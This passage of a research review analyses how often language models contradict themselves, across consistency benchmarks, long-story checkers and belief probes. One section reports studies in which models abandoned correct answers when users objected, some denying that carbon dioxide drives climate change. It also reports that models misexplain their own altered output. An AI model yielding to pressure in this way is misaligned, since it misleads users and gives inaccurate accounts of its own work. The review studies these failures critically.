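where pᵢ is the probability of each candidate token. They averaged this over the passages that contained consistency errors and over whole stories, for two models of the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba. For the model with 30 billion parameters, entropy was 1.28 bits in the error passages and 1.14 bits overall, a difference of 12%. For the model with 4 billion it was 1.28 against 1.07, or 19%.

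Li and colleagues conclude that the models choose wrongly more often when they are uncertain. That may be true, but they measured a correlation, and there is a simpler explanation for it. A contradiction in a story usually involves a name, number, date or place. Many tokens could plausibly come next at such points, whether or not the model has kept track of the plot. Far fewer are plausible within a phrase like "at the end of the". Passages that could contain a contradiction may therefore have higher entropy than average even when they are correct. A fairer comparison would match each contradictory passage with a consistent one that states the same kind of detail.

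Entropy measures uncertainty about words, which is different from uncertainty about facts. A model can split its probability between "physician" and "doctor" even when the character's job is clear. It can also assign high probability to a wrong name. Entropy alone is a weak warning sign, since a small difference between averages is little help in judging any one passage. To test whether contradictions occur because the model loses track of an earlier detail, researchers could insert a reminder of that detail just before the passage and see whether contradictions become rarer.

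The positions of the errors are also unclear evidence of forgetting. Li and colleagues found that a story tends to establish a fact 15–30% of the way through and contradict it at around 40–60%. On average, geographical contradictions were 31.0% of the story's length away from the original fact, and contradictions about dates were 29.7% away. Li and colleagues interpret these wide gaps as a sign that models need better long-range memory. But two points chosen at random in a text are on average 33% of its length apart, so gaps of about 30% could arise even if distance made no difference. If models forgot more as the distance grew, contradictions should also become more common toward the end, but they are most common near the middle.

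Shifts in narrative perspective had an average gap of 4.7%, far below the random figure, which suggests a local cause. The other types could plausibly occur because early details fade, but these data do not establish that.

### Lost context and user pressure in conversation

Models can lose early details in conversations in the same ways as in long texts, though the effect of length alone seems to vary. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested three models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, in conversations of different lengths and structures. Length affected accuracy, but each model had its own weak points, which single-question tests missed.

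A model may also contradict itself when a user objects to its answer. In the UNESCO and University College London study, researchers challenged 15 models on climate questions the models had answered correctly, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. Global Issues reports that every model gave way on some answers and that some denied that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure, according to *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026).

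About 80% of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. If the drop in accuracy counts every abandoned answer, the first objection overturned roughly a quarter of the models' correct answers (80% of 31 to 35 points). These reversals are the strongest evidence in the study, because "I don't think that's right" gives a model no reason to change a correct answer. A fabricated study at least looks like new information, and a model without access to the literature cannot easily check it.

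The published results do not show how particular products behave. In *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, Illingworth (2026) points out that the report names only two of the 15 models in this experiment and gives no results for individual models. Illingworth then tried the same kinds of pressure in 27 conversations with three chatbots. No chatbot changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini kept calling the claims false in every reply. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling them false in five of its nine conversations, four of them after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist. The test was very small, and a chatbot that stops calling a claim false has not necessarily endorsed it. Still, the results suggest that an average across 15 models does not reliably show how any one of them behaves.

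A model that changes its answer when challenged can correct a mistake. *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study based on 237 questions from the Chinese nurse licensing exam, challenged four systems over three rounds. Together the systems abandoned 149 correct answers and corrected 70 wrong ones. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro did worst by this measure, abandoning 43 correct answers and correcting 10 wrong ones.

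OpenAI's GPT-4o finished with 143 correct answers after losing 41 and gaining 18. If these counts compare first answers with final ones, it began with 166 right and 71 wrong, then abandoned about a quarter of its right answers and corrected about a quarter of its wrong ones. An objection led it to reconsider but did little to help it identify which answers needed changing.

In a broader study published in *Scientific Reports*, Marvin Slepian and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested seven models in long conversations. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek's R1. The team measured how readily each model reaffirmed misinformation when a conversation repeated false statements, how far increasingly argumentative prompts could persuade it, and whether it corrected an error when given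 a second chance.

The University of Arizona's *Study* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable to repeated falsehoods and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven models were more susceptible on obscure topics, from which the researchers infer that more training data on a topic makes a model harder to mislead. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, but mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers could not reliably interpret the sarcasm, so its ranking may reflect a measurement problem. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected their errors whenever they got a second chance.

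Slepian's team also saw some models alternate between accepting and rejecting the same false statement within one conversation, which they call "reverberation". This is the clearest case of self-contradiction in these studies. However, the experiment took three years, and the newest model in it dates from January 2025.

Many reversals under pressure are not contradictions in the strict sense, because the model withdraws its earlier answer. The conflict appears only when the conversation is compared with one in which nobody objected. Several independent tests show that pressure changes models' answers, but it is less certain how much it changes those of the newest models.

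### One set of beliefs or none?

When a model gives two incompatible answers, asking which one it really believes assumes that it has an underlying belief. The model may contain a single coherent set of beliefs that some of its answers misreport, or it may have only tendencies to give certain answers in certain contexts. "Belief" here can mean stored information that the model uses for every question about the same matter, without implying consciousness.

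If a model's conflicting answers misreport a single belief, researchers might be able to settle the conflict by reading that belief from the model's internal activity. If the model has no such belief, they would need another way to make its answers consistent.

Some of the behavior already described looks like misreporting. In one group of questions, Gu and Chen ask whether cats are mammals, then repeat the question with several negatives added. GPT-5.4 is very unlikely to lack this fact. Its score on such questions rose from 50% to 94% with reasoning switched on, so the difficulty seems to be working through the negatives.

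More direct evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to predict some property from a model's internal activity. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, wrote 85 statements based on 17 philosophical and logical cases, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, had to label each one as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It was right 55.3% of the time and called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes. Yet a probe that read its internal activity just before the answer could tell coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two groups, so guessing scores 0.5.)

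Comparing 79% with 55.3% exaggerates the gap, because the probe had two options and the model had four. When the model's labels are reduced to the same two options, its balanced accuracy is 0.67. The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on correctly labeled examples. Lee also notes that every coherent statement in the set was a control Lee had written, so the probe may have detected something else the controls had in common. Simple tests based on length and vocabulary performed close to chance, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

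Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, found a larger gap between models' internal activity and what they report. While each of 19 openly available models answered a simple factual question, Cetoli's software replaced every "the" in its output with an unrelated word, such as "canoe" or "scarf". The swap made the next few tokens harder to predict in all 19 models, so it had a measurable internal effect. But fewer than 0.1% of the replies stated that someone or something had substituted a word. Models that remarked on the odd word tended to explain it wrongly as a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question.

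This shows that a model's account of its own output can be wrong. It is weaker evidence for hidden beliefs, because any system that predicts text will become less certain after "canoe" appears in the middle of an ordinary sentence, whether or not it has a belief about what happened. Lee's experiment has a similar limit, since recognizing that a statement is incoherent is different from having a coherent view of the world.

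Coda-Forno and colleagues found evidence against the idea that a model has a single set of beliefs. After they had removed the reversal curse from their models, they looked at how the models stored the facts. If a model had one belief about Barrington and the film, its internal activity should be similar whether a question began with Barrington or with the film. But across 20 test facts, the activity for a fact and for its reverse remained far apart.

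A fact and its reverse could still have been connected by some regular transformation, as a map and its mirror image are. To test this, Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether a step from one fact led to its reverse or to some other fact. In the left-to-right model, the probe could not tell the reverse from an unrelated fact. In the model that reads both ways, it mainly confused the reverse with other facts about the same subject. The models behaved as if they had learned the fact as two separate entries. If so, a model could learn one entry correctly and the other wrongly.

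Coda-Forno and colleagues used a probe that could detect only linear relationships, and they acknowledge that a more complicated relationship might exist. Their experiments used small models and made-up facts. A large model trained on a fact thousands of times in many forms could store it differently.

When a model abandons a correct answer because a user objects, its outputs alone don't show whether it had a stable belief. A conversation does not change a model's parameters, so a model that abandons a climate fact in one session can still answer correctly in the next. It may have a stable belief and go along with the user anyway. Or the objection may become part of the context and make a different answer more likely, with no belief involved.

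An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would find the internal activity that corresponds to a claim and check whether it stays the same when rewording or pressure changes the answer. They would then alter that activity and see whether all the related answers change together. Neither Lee nor Coda-Forno and colleagues altered internal activity in this way, though Lee calls doing so the most informative next step.

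The findings so far are compatible with a mixture of the two views. A model could store several separate entries about one subject and also misreport what some of them contain. For the market report, the model might then have no single figure for 2024 behind its conflicting answers, even if some of its internal activity indicated that the answers were inconsistent.

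## How often do answers to related questions conflict?

Researchers measure how often a model's answers conflict by asking it several questions whose answers constrain one another, then checking whether the answers are consistent. In recent tests, the share of question sets that failed this check ranges from about 3% to more than half. Much of that spread comes from how difficult the questions are and what each test counts as a failure.

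### Building a cross-question test

An item starts with a rule, such as "every square is a rectangle." Its contrapositive is that any shape that isn't a rectangle isn't a square. Either statement implies that if a particular shape K isn't a rectangle, K isn't a square. The researcher turns these three statements into questions and asks each one in a new session.

1. Is every square a rectangle?
2. Is every shape that isn't a rectangle also not a square?
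3. Shape K is not a rectangle. Is K a square?

The correct answers are yes, yes and no. If the model may answer only yes or no, eight combinations are possible.

| Rule | Contrapositive | Is K a square? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Correct and consistent |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Contradiction |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Contradiction |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | Contradiction |
| No | No | Yes or no | Wrong but consistent |

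The last row contains no contradiction because denying the rule implies that some squares are not rectangles, and K could be one of them.

How often a model passes this item depends heavily on the scoring. If every answer must be right, one of the eight possible combinations of answers passes. If the answers only have to be ones that could all be true together, three pass. If the test only checks that the model doesn't accept the rule and its contrapositive while denying the conclusion, seven pass. A model that flipped a coin for each answer would therefore pass 12.5%, 37.5% or 87.5% of the time.

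All three kinds of scoring are in use. Gu and Chen require every answer to be right. *Sunny and Dark Outside?!* (2019), a study of models that answer questions about images, also called a model "perfectly consistent" on a set of questions only if it made no mistakes. Salla and colleagues used a logic solver on 390 cases to test whether the answers could all be true together.

The wording of the questions also affects how often answers conflict, because some models tend to answer yes. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites a case in which LLaMA-2 70B, an early open model from Meta, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. A model that answers yes to every question in the square item contradicts itself on the last one, but it would get full marks if that question asked whether K is something other than a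 square.

Early work on language models often looked at the steps of a single problem. In 2023 Angelica Chen and colleagues distinguished two kinds of inconsistency in multi-step reasoning. In one, a model fails to predict how it would answer a different prompt. In the other, its final answer changes when its own answers to the intermediate steps replace those steps. For example, a model might answer 42 for 17 + 25 and 126 for 42 × 3, yet answer 128 for (17 + 25) × 3. This example already compares answers across questions, since the three answers come from separate prompts and cannot all be true. Chen and colleagues found that several versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 did poorly on both kinds of consistency.

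### Failure rates on two benchmarks

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduced ConsistencyBench, which has 1,904 questions in 493 logically related sets, covering six categories of formal and commonsense reasoning. Some sets pair a conditional with its contrapositive. Others give a chain (A implies B, B implies C) and ask about the implied link from A to C. The paper tested eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 72B.

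GPT-4.1 did best, with 83.0% per-question accuracy but only 46.7% set-level consistency. Every model tested had a consistency score 36 to 57 percentage points below its accuracy.

GPT-4.1's first place is surprising, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are newer and generally stronger. The newer models may have been too cautious, as GPT-5.4's reasoning mode was in Gu and Chen's test. Commonsense questions can also have debatable answer keys, so a careful model may lose marks for a defensible answer. Either way, the ranking is a poor guide to which model contradicts itself least.

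*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* describes a larger benchmark, ECF-Bench, with 3,200 suites of questions on propositional logic, categories (such as whether all members of one class belong to another) and multi-step inference. The Z3 solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true together, certified the correct answers. A model fails a suite if it affirms the premises in separate queries but denies a conclusion that follows from them.

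Seven models failed between 17% and 58% of the time, depending on the depth of the reasoning and the logical structure. GPT-4, a 2023 model and the only one the abstract names, failed 18.7% of the time overall before the researchers tried any remedies. Asking models to reason step by step reduced failures but did not eliminate them.

These rates are not directly comparable to the worse ones on ConsistencyBench, because the two benchmarks count different things. A model that wrongly denies a premise cannot fail an ECF-Bench suite, because the conclusion no longer follows from what it has accepted, so a model that denied everything would have a failure rate of zero.

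### Do ordinary errors explain the gap?

The drop from 83.0% to 46.7% looks like evidence of a special weakness in keeping answers consistent, but ordinary errors could produce it. A set on ConsistencyBench has about 3.9 questions on average. If a model answers each one correctly with probability 0.83 and its errors are independent, the share of sets without any error is about

0.83^3.9 ≈ 0.48

This calculation is the reference's own. The result, 48%, is within two points of the 46.7% that GPT-4.1 scored.

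The comparison is exact only if every answer in a consistent set must be right. The abstract of *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* does not define "consistent". The close match suggests, but does not prove, that ConsistencyBench uses this common definition. If sets with wrong answers could also pass when their answers fit together, independent errors would leave slightly more than 48% of sets consistent, and GPT-4.1 would be a little less consistent than its accuracy predicts. For the square item, 83% accuracy predicts 57% consistency under the stricter definition and 60% under the looser one.

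For some of the other models, independent errors do not fully explain the gap between accuracy and set-level consistency. With sets of this size and equally difficult questions, such errors can produce a gap of at most about 46 points, which occurs when accuracy is about 62% and only 16% of sets are free of errors. The largest gap on ConsistencyBench was 57 points.

A gap that wide means that the errors are spread across many sets, each of which fails because of a single wrong answer. This would happen if most sets contained one question of a type that the model often gets wrong. The model would then have a systematic weakness, but it could be a weakness with contrapositives or negatives, for example, without a separate problem in keeping its answers consistent.

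Gu and Chen's results allow a better check, because their definition is known and they report scores for each type of rewording. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but its average accuracy across all five versions was only about 90.5%. If errors were independent, that average would leave 61% of the groups fully correct (0.905⁵), close to the 60.3% that Gu and Chen measured. GPT-5.4 averaged about 96.6%, so independent errors would leave 84% of the groups fully correct, and the measured figure was 86.6%. These averages are approximate because Gu and Chen score each rewording jointly with its base question.

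The 38.6-point gap for GPT-5.4-mini therefore arises because the model is less accurate on the harder versions than on the base questions, and because errors on the harder versions add up across a group. These two causes are enough to explain the figures without assuming a further defect.

The ECF-Bench results are harder to explain by independent errors alone. Suppose errors are independent, each suite has at least two premises, and a model has the same accuracy, a, on premises and conclusions. If the failure rate is a share of all suites, it can be at most a²(1 − a), which never exceeds 15%. The reported rates, 17% to 58%, are all higher. If the rate instead covers only suites whose premises the model accepted, it is the model's error rate on the conclusions, and the reported rates are high for models that do well on single questions. Under either reading, the most likely explanation is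 that the conclusions are harder than the premises, because reaching them takes several steps.

If most contradictions are ordinary errors, a more accurate model will also be more consistent, but the accuracy it needs is high. A model with independent errors would have to answer about 98.7% of the questions correctly to get 95% of sets fully right on a benchmark like ConsistencyBench. For a report that rests on 20 related answers, it would need 99.7% accuracy to have a 95% chance of getting them all right.

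### Loops in a timeline

A different kind of test needs no answer key. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models to compare every pair of items in a group, in both directions. For example, they might ask whether event A came before event B, and also whether B came before A. They drew an arrow for each answer. If the answers are consistent, the items can be arranged in a line with every arrow pointing forward. If a model places A before B, B before C and C before A, the arrows form a loop, and no order of events fits all three answers.

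Finding the smallest number of arrows to change is computationally hard, so Lin and colleagues used an approximate method. They sorted the items by the number of arrows pointing at each one, then counted the arrows that still pointed backward. Their inconsistency score is

I = E_rev / (N(N − 1)/2)

where E_rev is the number of backward arrows, N is the number of items and N(N − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. Since the sorting may miss the best order, the score can overstate the inconsistency.

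The larger models usually did well. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1.1% and 9.5% on three timelines of 20 items each, and GPT-4o scored between 1.1% and 13.7%. A score of 9.5% amounts to only 18 backward arrows among 380 answers. When GPT-4o compared 20 US cities from east to west and from north to south, its answers contained no inconsistencies.

Smaller models did far worse on the same map. On the east-west questions, Llama-3-8B scored 82.2% for the cities and 88.2% for the 51 entries in the list of states. By a rough estimate, a model that answered at random would score about 82% and 89%. DeepSeek-V2-16B's scores were just as close to these figures, so neither model's answers reflected much of a coherent map.

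Lin and colleagues attribute many of the east-west mistakes to negative longitudes. Places in the United States have longitudes such as −82° and −91°, and the models often misjudged which of the two is farther east. But a model that made this mistake every time would produce a perfectly reversed map, which has an inconsistency score of zero, so the high scores must come from answers that changed from one comparison to the next.

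In other trials, the prompt gave enough information to determine the correct answers, so the score is an error rate, though the paper still calls it inconsistency. This rate varied greatly with the difficulty of the task. GPT-4o made no errors on a fictional map when the prompt listed the coordinates of all 20 points, but about 73% of its answers were wrong when the prompt gave only each point's position relative to the previous one.

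DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself about a family tree with 11 people. From ten stated relationships, it inferred that the same person was one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother. Its error rate on this task was 9.8%, compared with 2.0% for o4-mini and 68.6% for Llama-3-8B.

### Recognizing which statements fit together

A model could contradict itself because it cannot tell which statements are compatible. *LogiConBench*, an ICLR 2026 benchmark, tests this ability by giving a model all the statements in one prompt and having it judge how they fit together. The benchmark score therefore does not measure how often the model's own answers conflict.

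The software behind the benchmark builds networks of propositions linked by logical relations, then translates two to five of the propositions into English. It uses the relations to work out every combination of true and false that the statements allow. For "the lamp is on" and "the lamp is on and the door is open", the only impossible combination of the four is that the first statement is false and the second is true.

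The easier task gives a model one combination of statements and asks whether it leads to a contradiction. Of the fourteen models tested in *LogiConBench*, the strongest, including GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 Fast, usually answered 85–95% of these questions correctly. Many others did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-4o scored 33% on pairs of statements when it saw no worked examples.

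A score below chance on a two-way question suggests trouble with the instructions or the answer format as well as with logic. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results also suggest this, since its accuracy on pairs rose from 59% to 85% when the prompt included three examples. Some models had a strong bias toward one answer. With five statements and no examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted almost every combination as consistent, so it correctly judged 95% of the consistent combinations but only 2% of the inconsistent ones.

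The harder task is to list every combination of true and false that a set of statements allows. GPT-5 had the best exact accuracy, 34%, and most other models stayed below 1%. On easier problems with shorter statements and less reasoning, GPT-5 reached 58%. One missing combination makes the whole answer wrong, and five statements have 32 possible combinations. A model that judged each one with 97% accuracy, with independent errors, would get the whole list right only 38% of the time. The low scores therefore show that models struggle to list every combination, though they may still be fairly good at judging any single one.

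LogiConBench was designed to be harder than earlier datasets because GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast already scored above 95% on them. Those scores are compatible with ConsistencyBench's 46.7% because they measure accuracy on older, easier material. Even at 95% accuracy, independent errors would put at least one wrong answer in nearly a fifth of question sets averaging 3.9 questions.

### Which models the figures cover

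The table lists the main results. The percentages are not comparable across rows because each test defines failure differently.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* | Probably any wrong answer in a set | 18, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best model (GPT-4.1) consistent on 46.7% of sets |
| *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* | Affirming the premises but denying the conclusion | Seven, including GPT-4 | Failure rates of 17% to 58% |
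| Gu and Chen | Any wrong answer among five versions of a question | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | From 60.3% of groups fully correct (GPT-5.4-mini) to 96.9% (o4-mini) |
| Lin and colleagues | Comparisons that fit no single order | 12, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 | Inconsistency of 0% to 89.7% on real dates and places |
| *LogiConBench* | Any omission or mistake in a list of consistent combinations | 14, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best model (GPT-5) exactly right 34% of the time |

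The newest models in the table are GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, which Gu and Chen tested in April 2026. Models released since the middle of 2026 are stronger at mathematics and multi-step reasoning, so they would probably do better on items like these, but this is untested.

Larger models are not always more consistent. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) examined the probabilities that models assign to related statements instead of the answers they write. For example, a model that assigns a high probability to a statement should assign a low one to its negation. Models from three families often failed such tests, especially those involving negation or mutually exclusive places. In all three families, larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones on chains of inference and simple implications.

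According to the paper, larger models do not necessarily reason worse overall. They may distribute probability differently among related statements, which can make them less consistent under one rule but more consistent under others. A model's probabilities can also be inconsistent when its written answers agree. For example, a model that gives 90% to a statement and 70% to something the statement implies would answer yes to both.

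### The same questions every day

Benchmarks made of logic puzzles show little about the questions people usually ask. In 2026, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put more everyday questions to leading chatbots, repeating the same ones every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports on repeated answers to 22 of the questions. Fact checkers marked these answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested public issues such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

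Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the plan for the project, defines consistency as giving "materially the same answer" over time and across different wordings. Under this definition, answers that differ in important details are inconsistent even if they don't contradict each other.

Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive topics.

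Clear failures thus seem to have been uncommon, which is reassuring compared with the benchmark figures, but the two kinds of test measure different things. Full Fact compared answers to one question at a time, so its test would not count an error repeated in every answer, or a conflict between answers to different questions, as a failure of consistency. Most benchmark sets also contain deliberately awkward questions, such as contrapositives, that people rarely ask a chatbot.

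Full Fact found two other weaknesses that make contradictions harder to count. Chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied in all four nations. Two answers may therefore differ only because one describes an outdated policy, or because one gives England's rules and the other Scotland's without naming either nation.

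## How often does a long text contradict itself?

In a long text the model chooses what to state, so a checker must first find the statements that bear on each other. When researchers ask separate questions, they already know which answers to compare. Measured rates depend heavily on the checker. Li and colleagues found about one consistency error in every eleven stories of about 9,000 words written by GPT-5-Reasoning. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, found more than five kinds of error per story of similar length by GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model from the same company.

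### How ConStory-Bench counts errors

Li and colleagues published their benchmark, ConStory-Bench, in March 2026. They took stories from seven public collections and had OpenAI's o4-mini turn them into 2,000 prompts, each asking for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. One is about a dog that must give up table scraps for a strict diet. Of the prompts, 751 give a minimal plot, 432 ask the model to continue an opening, 422 ask it to expand an outline, and 395 supply a beginning and an ending for it to connect.

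The benchmark sorts errors into five categories with 19 subtypes:

- **Timeline and plot:** conflicting dates, conflicting durations, events that cannot be simultaneous, effects without causes, faulty causal logic and abandoned plot elements.
- **Characterization:** contradictory memories, implausible knowledge, fluctuating skills and forgotten abilities.
- **World-building:** broken rules of the fictional world, ignored social norms and inconsistent geography.
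- **Factual detail:** mismatched appearances, names and quantities.
- **Narrative and style:** unexplained shifts in perspective, tone or style.

Some of these are not strictly contradictions. An unresolved mystery is an omission, and a character's forgetting to use a skill does not make the earlier text false.

The checker, also o4-mini, works in four stages. For each category, it extracts passages from the story that might conflict. It then compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For each contradiction, it records the two quotations, their positions, its reasoning and the type of error. Finally, it puts these records into a standard format. Because it compares only pairs, it can miss conflicts that need three or more claims, like the one in the market report.

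It can also report conflicts that are not there. Li and colleagues present five sample detections, one for each category. In one, a character's eyes are blue in one paragraph and emerald in another, which is a clear contradiction. In another, a narrator began hitchhiking "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later reports having done it for about six years, but both can be true if the story takes place around 1996. A third pairs the ruins of an opera house with a night when the building was full of life, but that night could have come before the building fell into ruin.

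To compare stories of different lengths, Li and colleagues calculate the consistency error density (CED):

CED = e / (w / 10,000)

where e is the number of errors in a story and w is its length in words. An 8,000-word story with two errors has a density of 2 / 0.8 = 2.5. A model's score is the average over its stories. Suppose it also writes a 10,000-word story with three errors, a 6,000-word story with one, and two stories of 8,000 and 800 words with none. The five densities are 2.5, 3.0, 1.67, 0 and 0, and their average is 1.43.

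In their own worked example, Li and colleagues instead divide all six errors by the total of 32,800 words, which gives 1.83 errors per 10,000 words. The choice of calculation also affects the scores of real models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.37 errors in 8,929 words, or about 0.41 per 10,000, but its published score is 0.520.

### Low scores and short stories

The benchmark covers models from 2025 and earlier. The table shows some of the results, including those for DOME, a writing system that keeps a record of characters and events.

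| Model or system | Average words per story | Errors per story | CED |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| DOME | 8,399 | 0.84 | 1.033 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 |
| LongAlign-13B | 1,624 | 0.20 | 3.664 |

GPT-5-Reasoning made no more errors per story than GPT-4o, although its stories were about seven times as long. Four models had an average density above 3 errors per 10,000 words, and all of them wrote far less than the prompts requested. LongAlign-13B has the highest average density in the table but made fewer errors per story than Claude Sonnet 4.5. About 90% of LongAlign's stories had fewer than 1,000 words. One error in a 500-word story gives a density of 20, so a few such stories can dominate the average. Dividing LongAlign's average errors per story by its average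 story length gives only about 1.2 errors per 10,000 words.

Li and colleagues therefore add a second measure that rewards length. For each prompt, they rank the models by

Q = w / (1 + e)

and then average each model's ranks. GPT-5-Reasoning comes first on this measure as well. But the formula sets an arbitrary price on errors. A 9,000-word story with one error scores 4,500, the same as an error-free story half as long.

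For most models, density was highest on prompts that gave only a minimal plot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a density of 0.67 on these prompts and between 0.39 and 0.50 on the other three types. This may be because a model that invents most of the story has more details of its own to keep consistent.

Li and colleagues also found that stories with errors of factual detail tended to have errors of characterization, and they suggest a shared cause. But the correlation was only 0.304, and they calculated it across stories from all the models. Longer stories and stories by weaker models contain more errors of most kinds, which could create such a correlation without any shared cause.

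### The middle of the story

Li and colleagues claim that contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through a story, but the average position they publish falls in that range for only two of seven subtypes: conflicting dates (48.9%) and conflicting quantities (40.6%).

Part of the mismatch comes from the checker's labels. The "contradiction" should be the later of the two passages, but it isn't always. For shifts in perspective, the average contradiction comes at 12.2% of the story, before the average original fact at 13.7%. The published averages, which include the gap between the two passages, are enough to work out where the later one falls, whichever label it has:

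later position = (fact + contradiction + gap) / 2

For geography, this gives (20.4 + 39.2 + 31.0) / 2 = 45.3%, and for dates it gives 50.6%. Four of the other subtypes fall between about 40% and 44%, and only shifts in perspective come much earlier, at 15.3%. For most types of error, the later passage is therefore near the middle on average.

An average position near the middle of a story does not show that errors cluster there, because evenly spread errors would also average 50%. The figures for single models are even less certain. GPT-5-Reasoning's conflicting dates appear on average 90.6% of the way through, but its error rates imply only about 40 timeline errors of all six subtypes in 1,990 stories, so a handful of late errors could produce that average.

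### Why a newer model scores 48 times worse

In September 2026, Wan and Chen used 100 of the ConStory-Bench prompts to test their own writing method. For comparison, they had models write each story in a single response.

| | Li and colleagues | Wan and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | GPT-5-Reasoning | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Prompts | 2,000, of four types | 100, all with a minimal plot |
| Average length | 9,050 words | 9,721 words |
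| Stories accepted | Any length | 8,000 to 12,000 words |
| Judge | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Errors per 10,000 words | 0.113 | 5.428 subtypes, or 7.961 contradictions |

The last row contains two figures for Luna because Wan and Chen noticed that the code released with ConStory-Bench counts how many of the 19 subtypes occur in a story, not how many contradictions. Three separate conflicts over dates therefore count once. The comparable figure for Luna is 5.428 (48 times GPT-5-Reasoning's score) if the published ConStory-Bench scores come from that code, or 7.961 (70 times) if they count every contradiction, as the paper's formula implies.

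The prompts explain little of this difference. GPT-5-Reasoning scored 0.11 on the minimal-plot prompts, almost the same as its overall score, and these prompts raised no model's density by more than about 60%. The stories were also similar in length. Luna might contradict itself more than GPT-5-Reasoning, but there is no reason to expect a newer model to do so 48 times as often.

That leaves the judge and its instructions as the most likely explanation. Changing the instructions alone can have a large effect. Wan and Chen tell their judge to report only errors that appear after a marker in the text. In a trial on 20 stories, they ran the judge once without a marker and once with every chapter marked. Marking every chapter nearly tripled the number of reports, and manual review confirmed almost the same share of them. The judge found about 38% of the confirmed errors without a marker and 91%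 with every chapter marked, so most of the extra reports were not false alarms.

The older checker probably missed many errors. It found 55% of the contradictions planted in a test, and correcting for that would not quite double its rates, but natural contradictions may be harder to find than planted ones. The newer judge may overcount. When Wan and Chen planted single contradictions in stories, the judge filed each one under about four subtypes on average. They recommend counting subtypes as the more conservative method, but this duplication inflates that count too. If natural errors were duplicated as often, 5.4 subtypes per 10,000 words would correspond to about 1.4 separate contradictions, still 12 times the score of GPT-5-Reasoning.

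So neither 0.113 nor 5.428 can be taken as the rate at which language models contradict themselves in stories. Researchers could have both judges read the same stories to find out how much of the difference comes from the judge. Until then, a density is useful mainly for comparing writers under one judge with the same instructions. In Wan and Chen's test, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 9.293 contradictions per 10,000 words when writing directly, compared with Luna's 7.961.

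The two studies agree more closely on which errors are common. Li and colleagues found most errors in factual details and timelines. In Wan and Chen's results for Luna, these two categories make up 71% of the reported contradictions, and conflicting quantities are the largest single subtype.

### Length and the number of contradictions

A longer text gives a model more earlier claims to contradict. Li and colleagues found that the number of contradictions grows roughly in proportion to length. If every pair of claims were equally likely to conflict, the number would grow faster, roughly quadrupling when the length doubled. The correlation between length and errors was 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp but only 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a straight line fits some models much better than others.

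The number of reported contradictions could also grow slowly because the judge misses more of them in longer texts. Wan and Chen had a judge read complete stories of 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 words. It reported averages of 3.7, 6.8 and 9.3 contradictions, so stories five times as long had only two and a half times as many reported contradictions. Wan and Chen argue that a judge cannot list every contradiction in a text that long.

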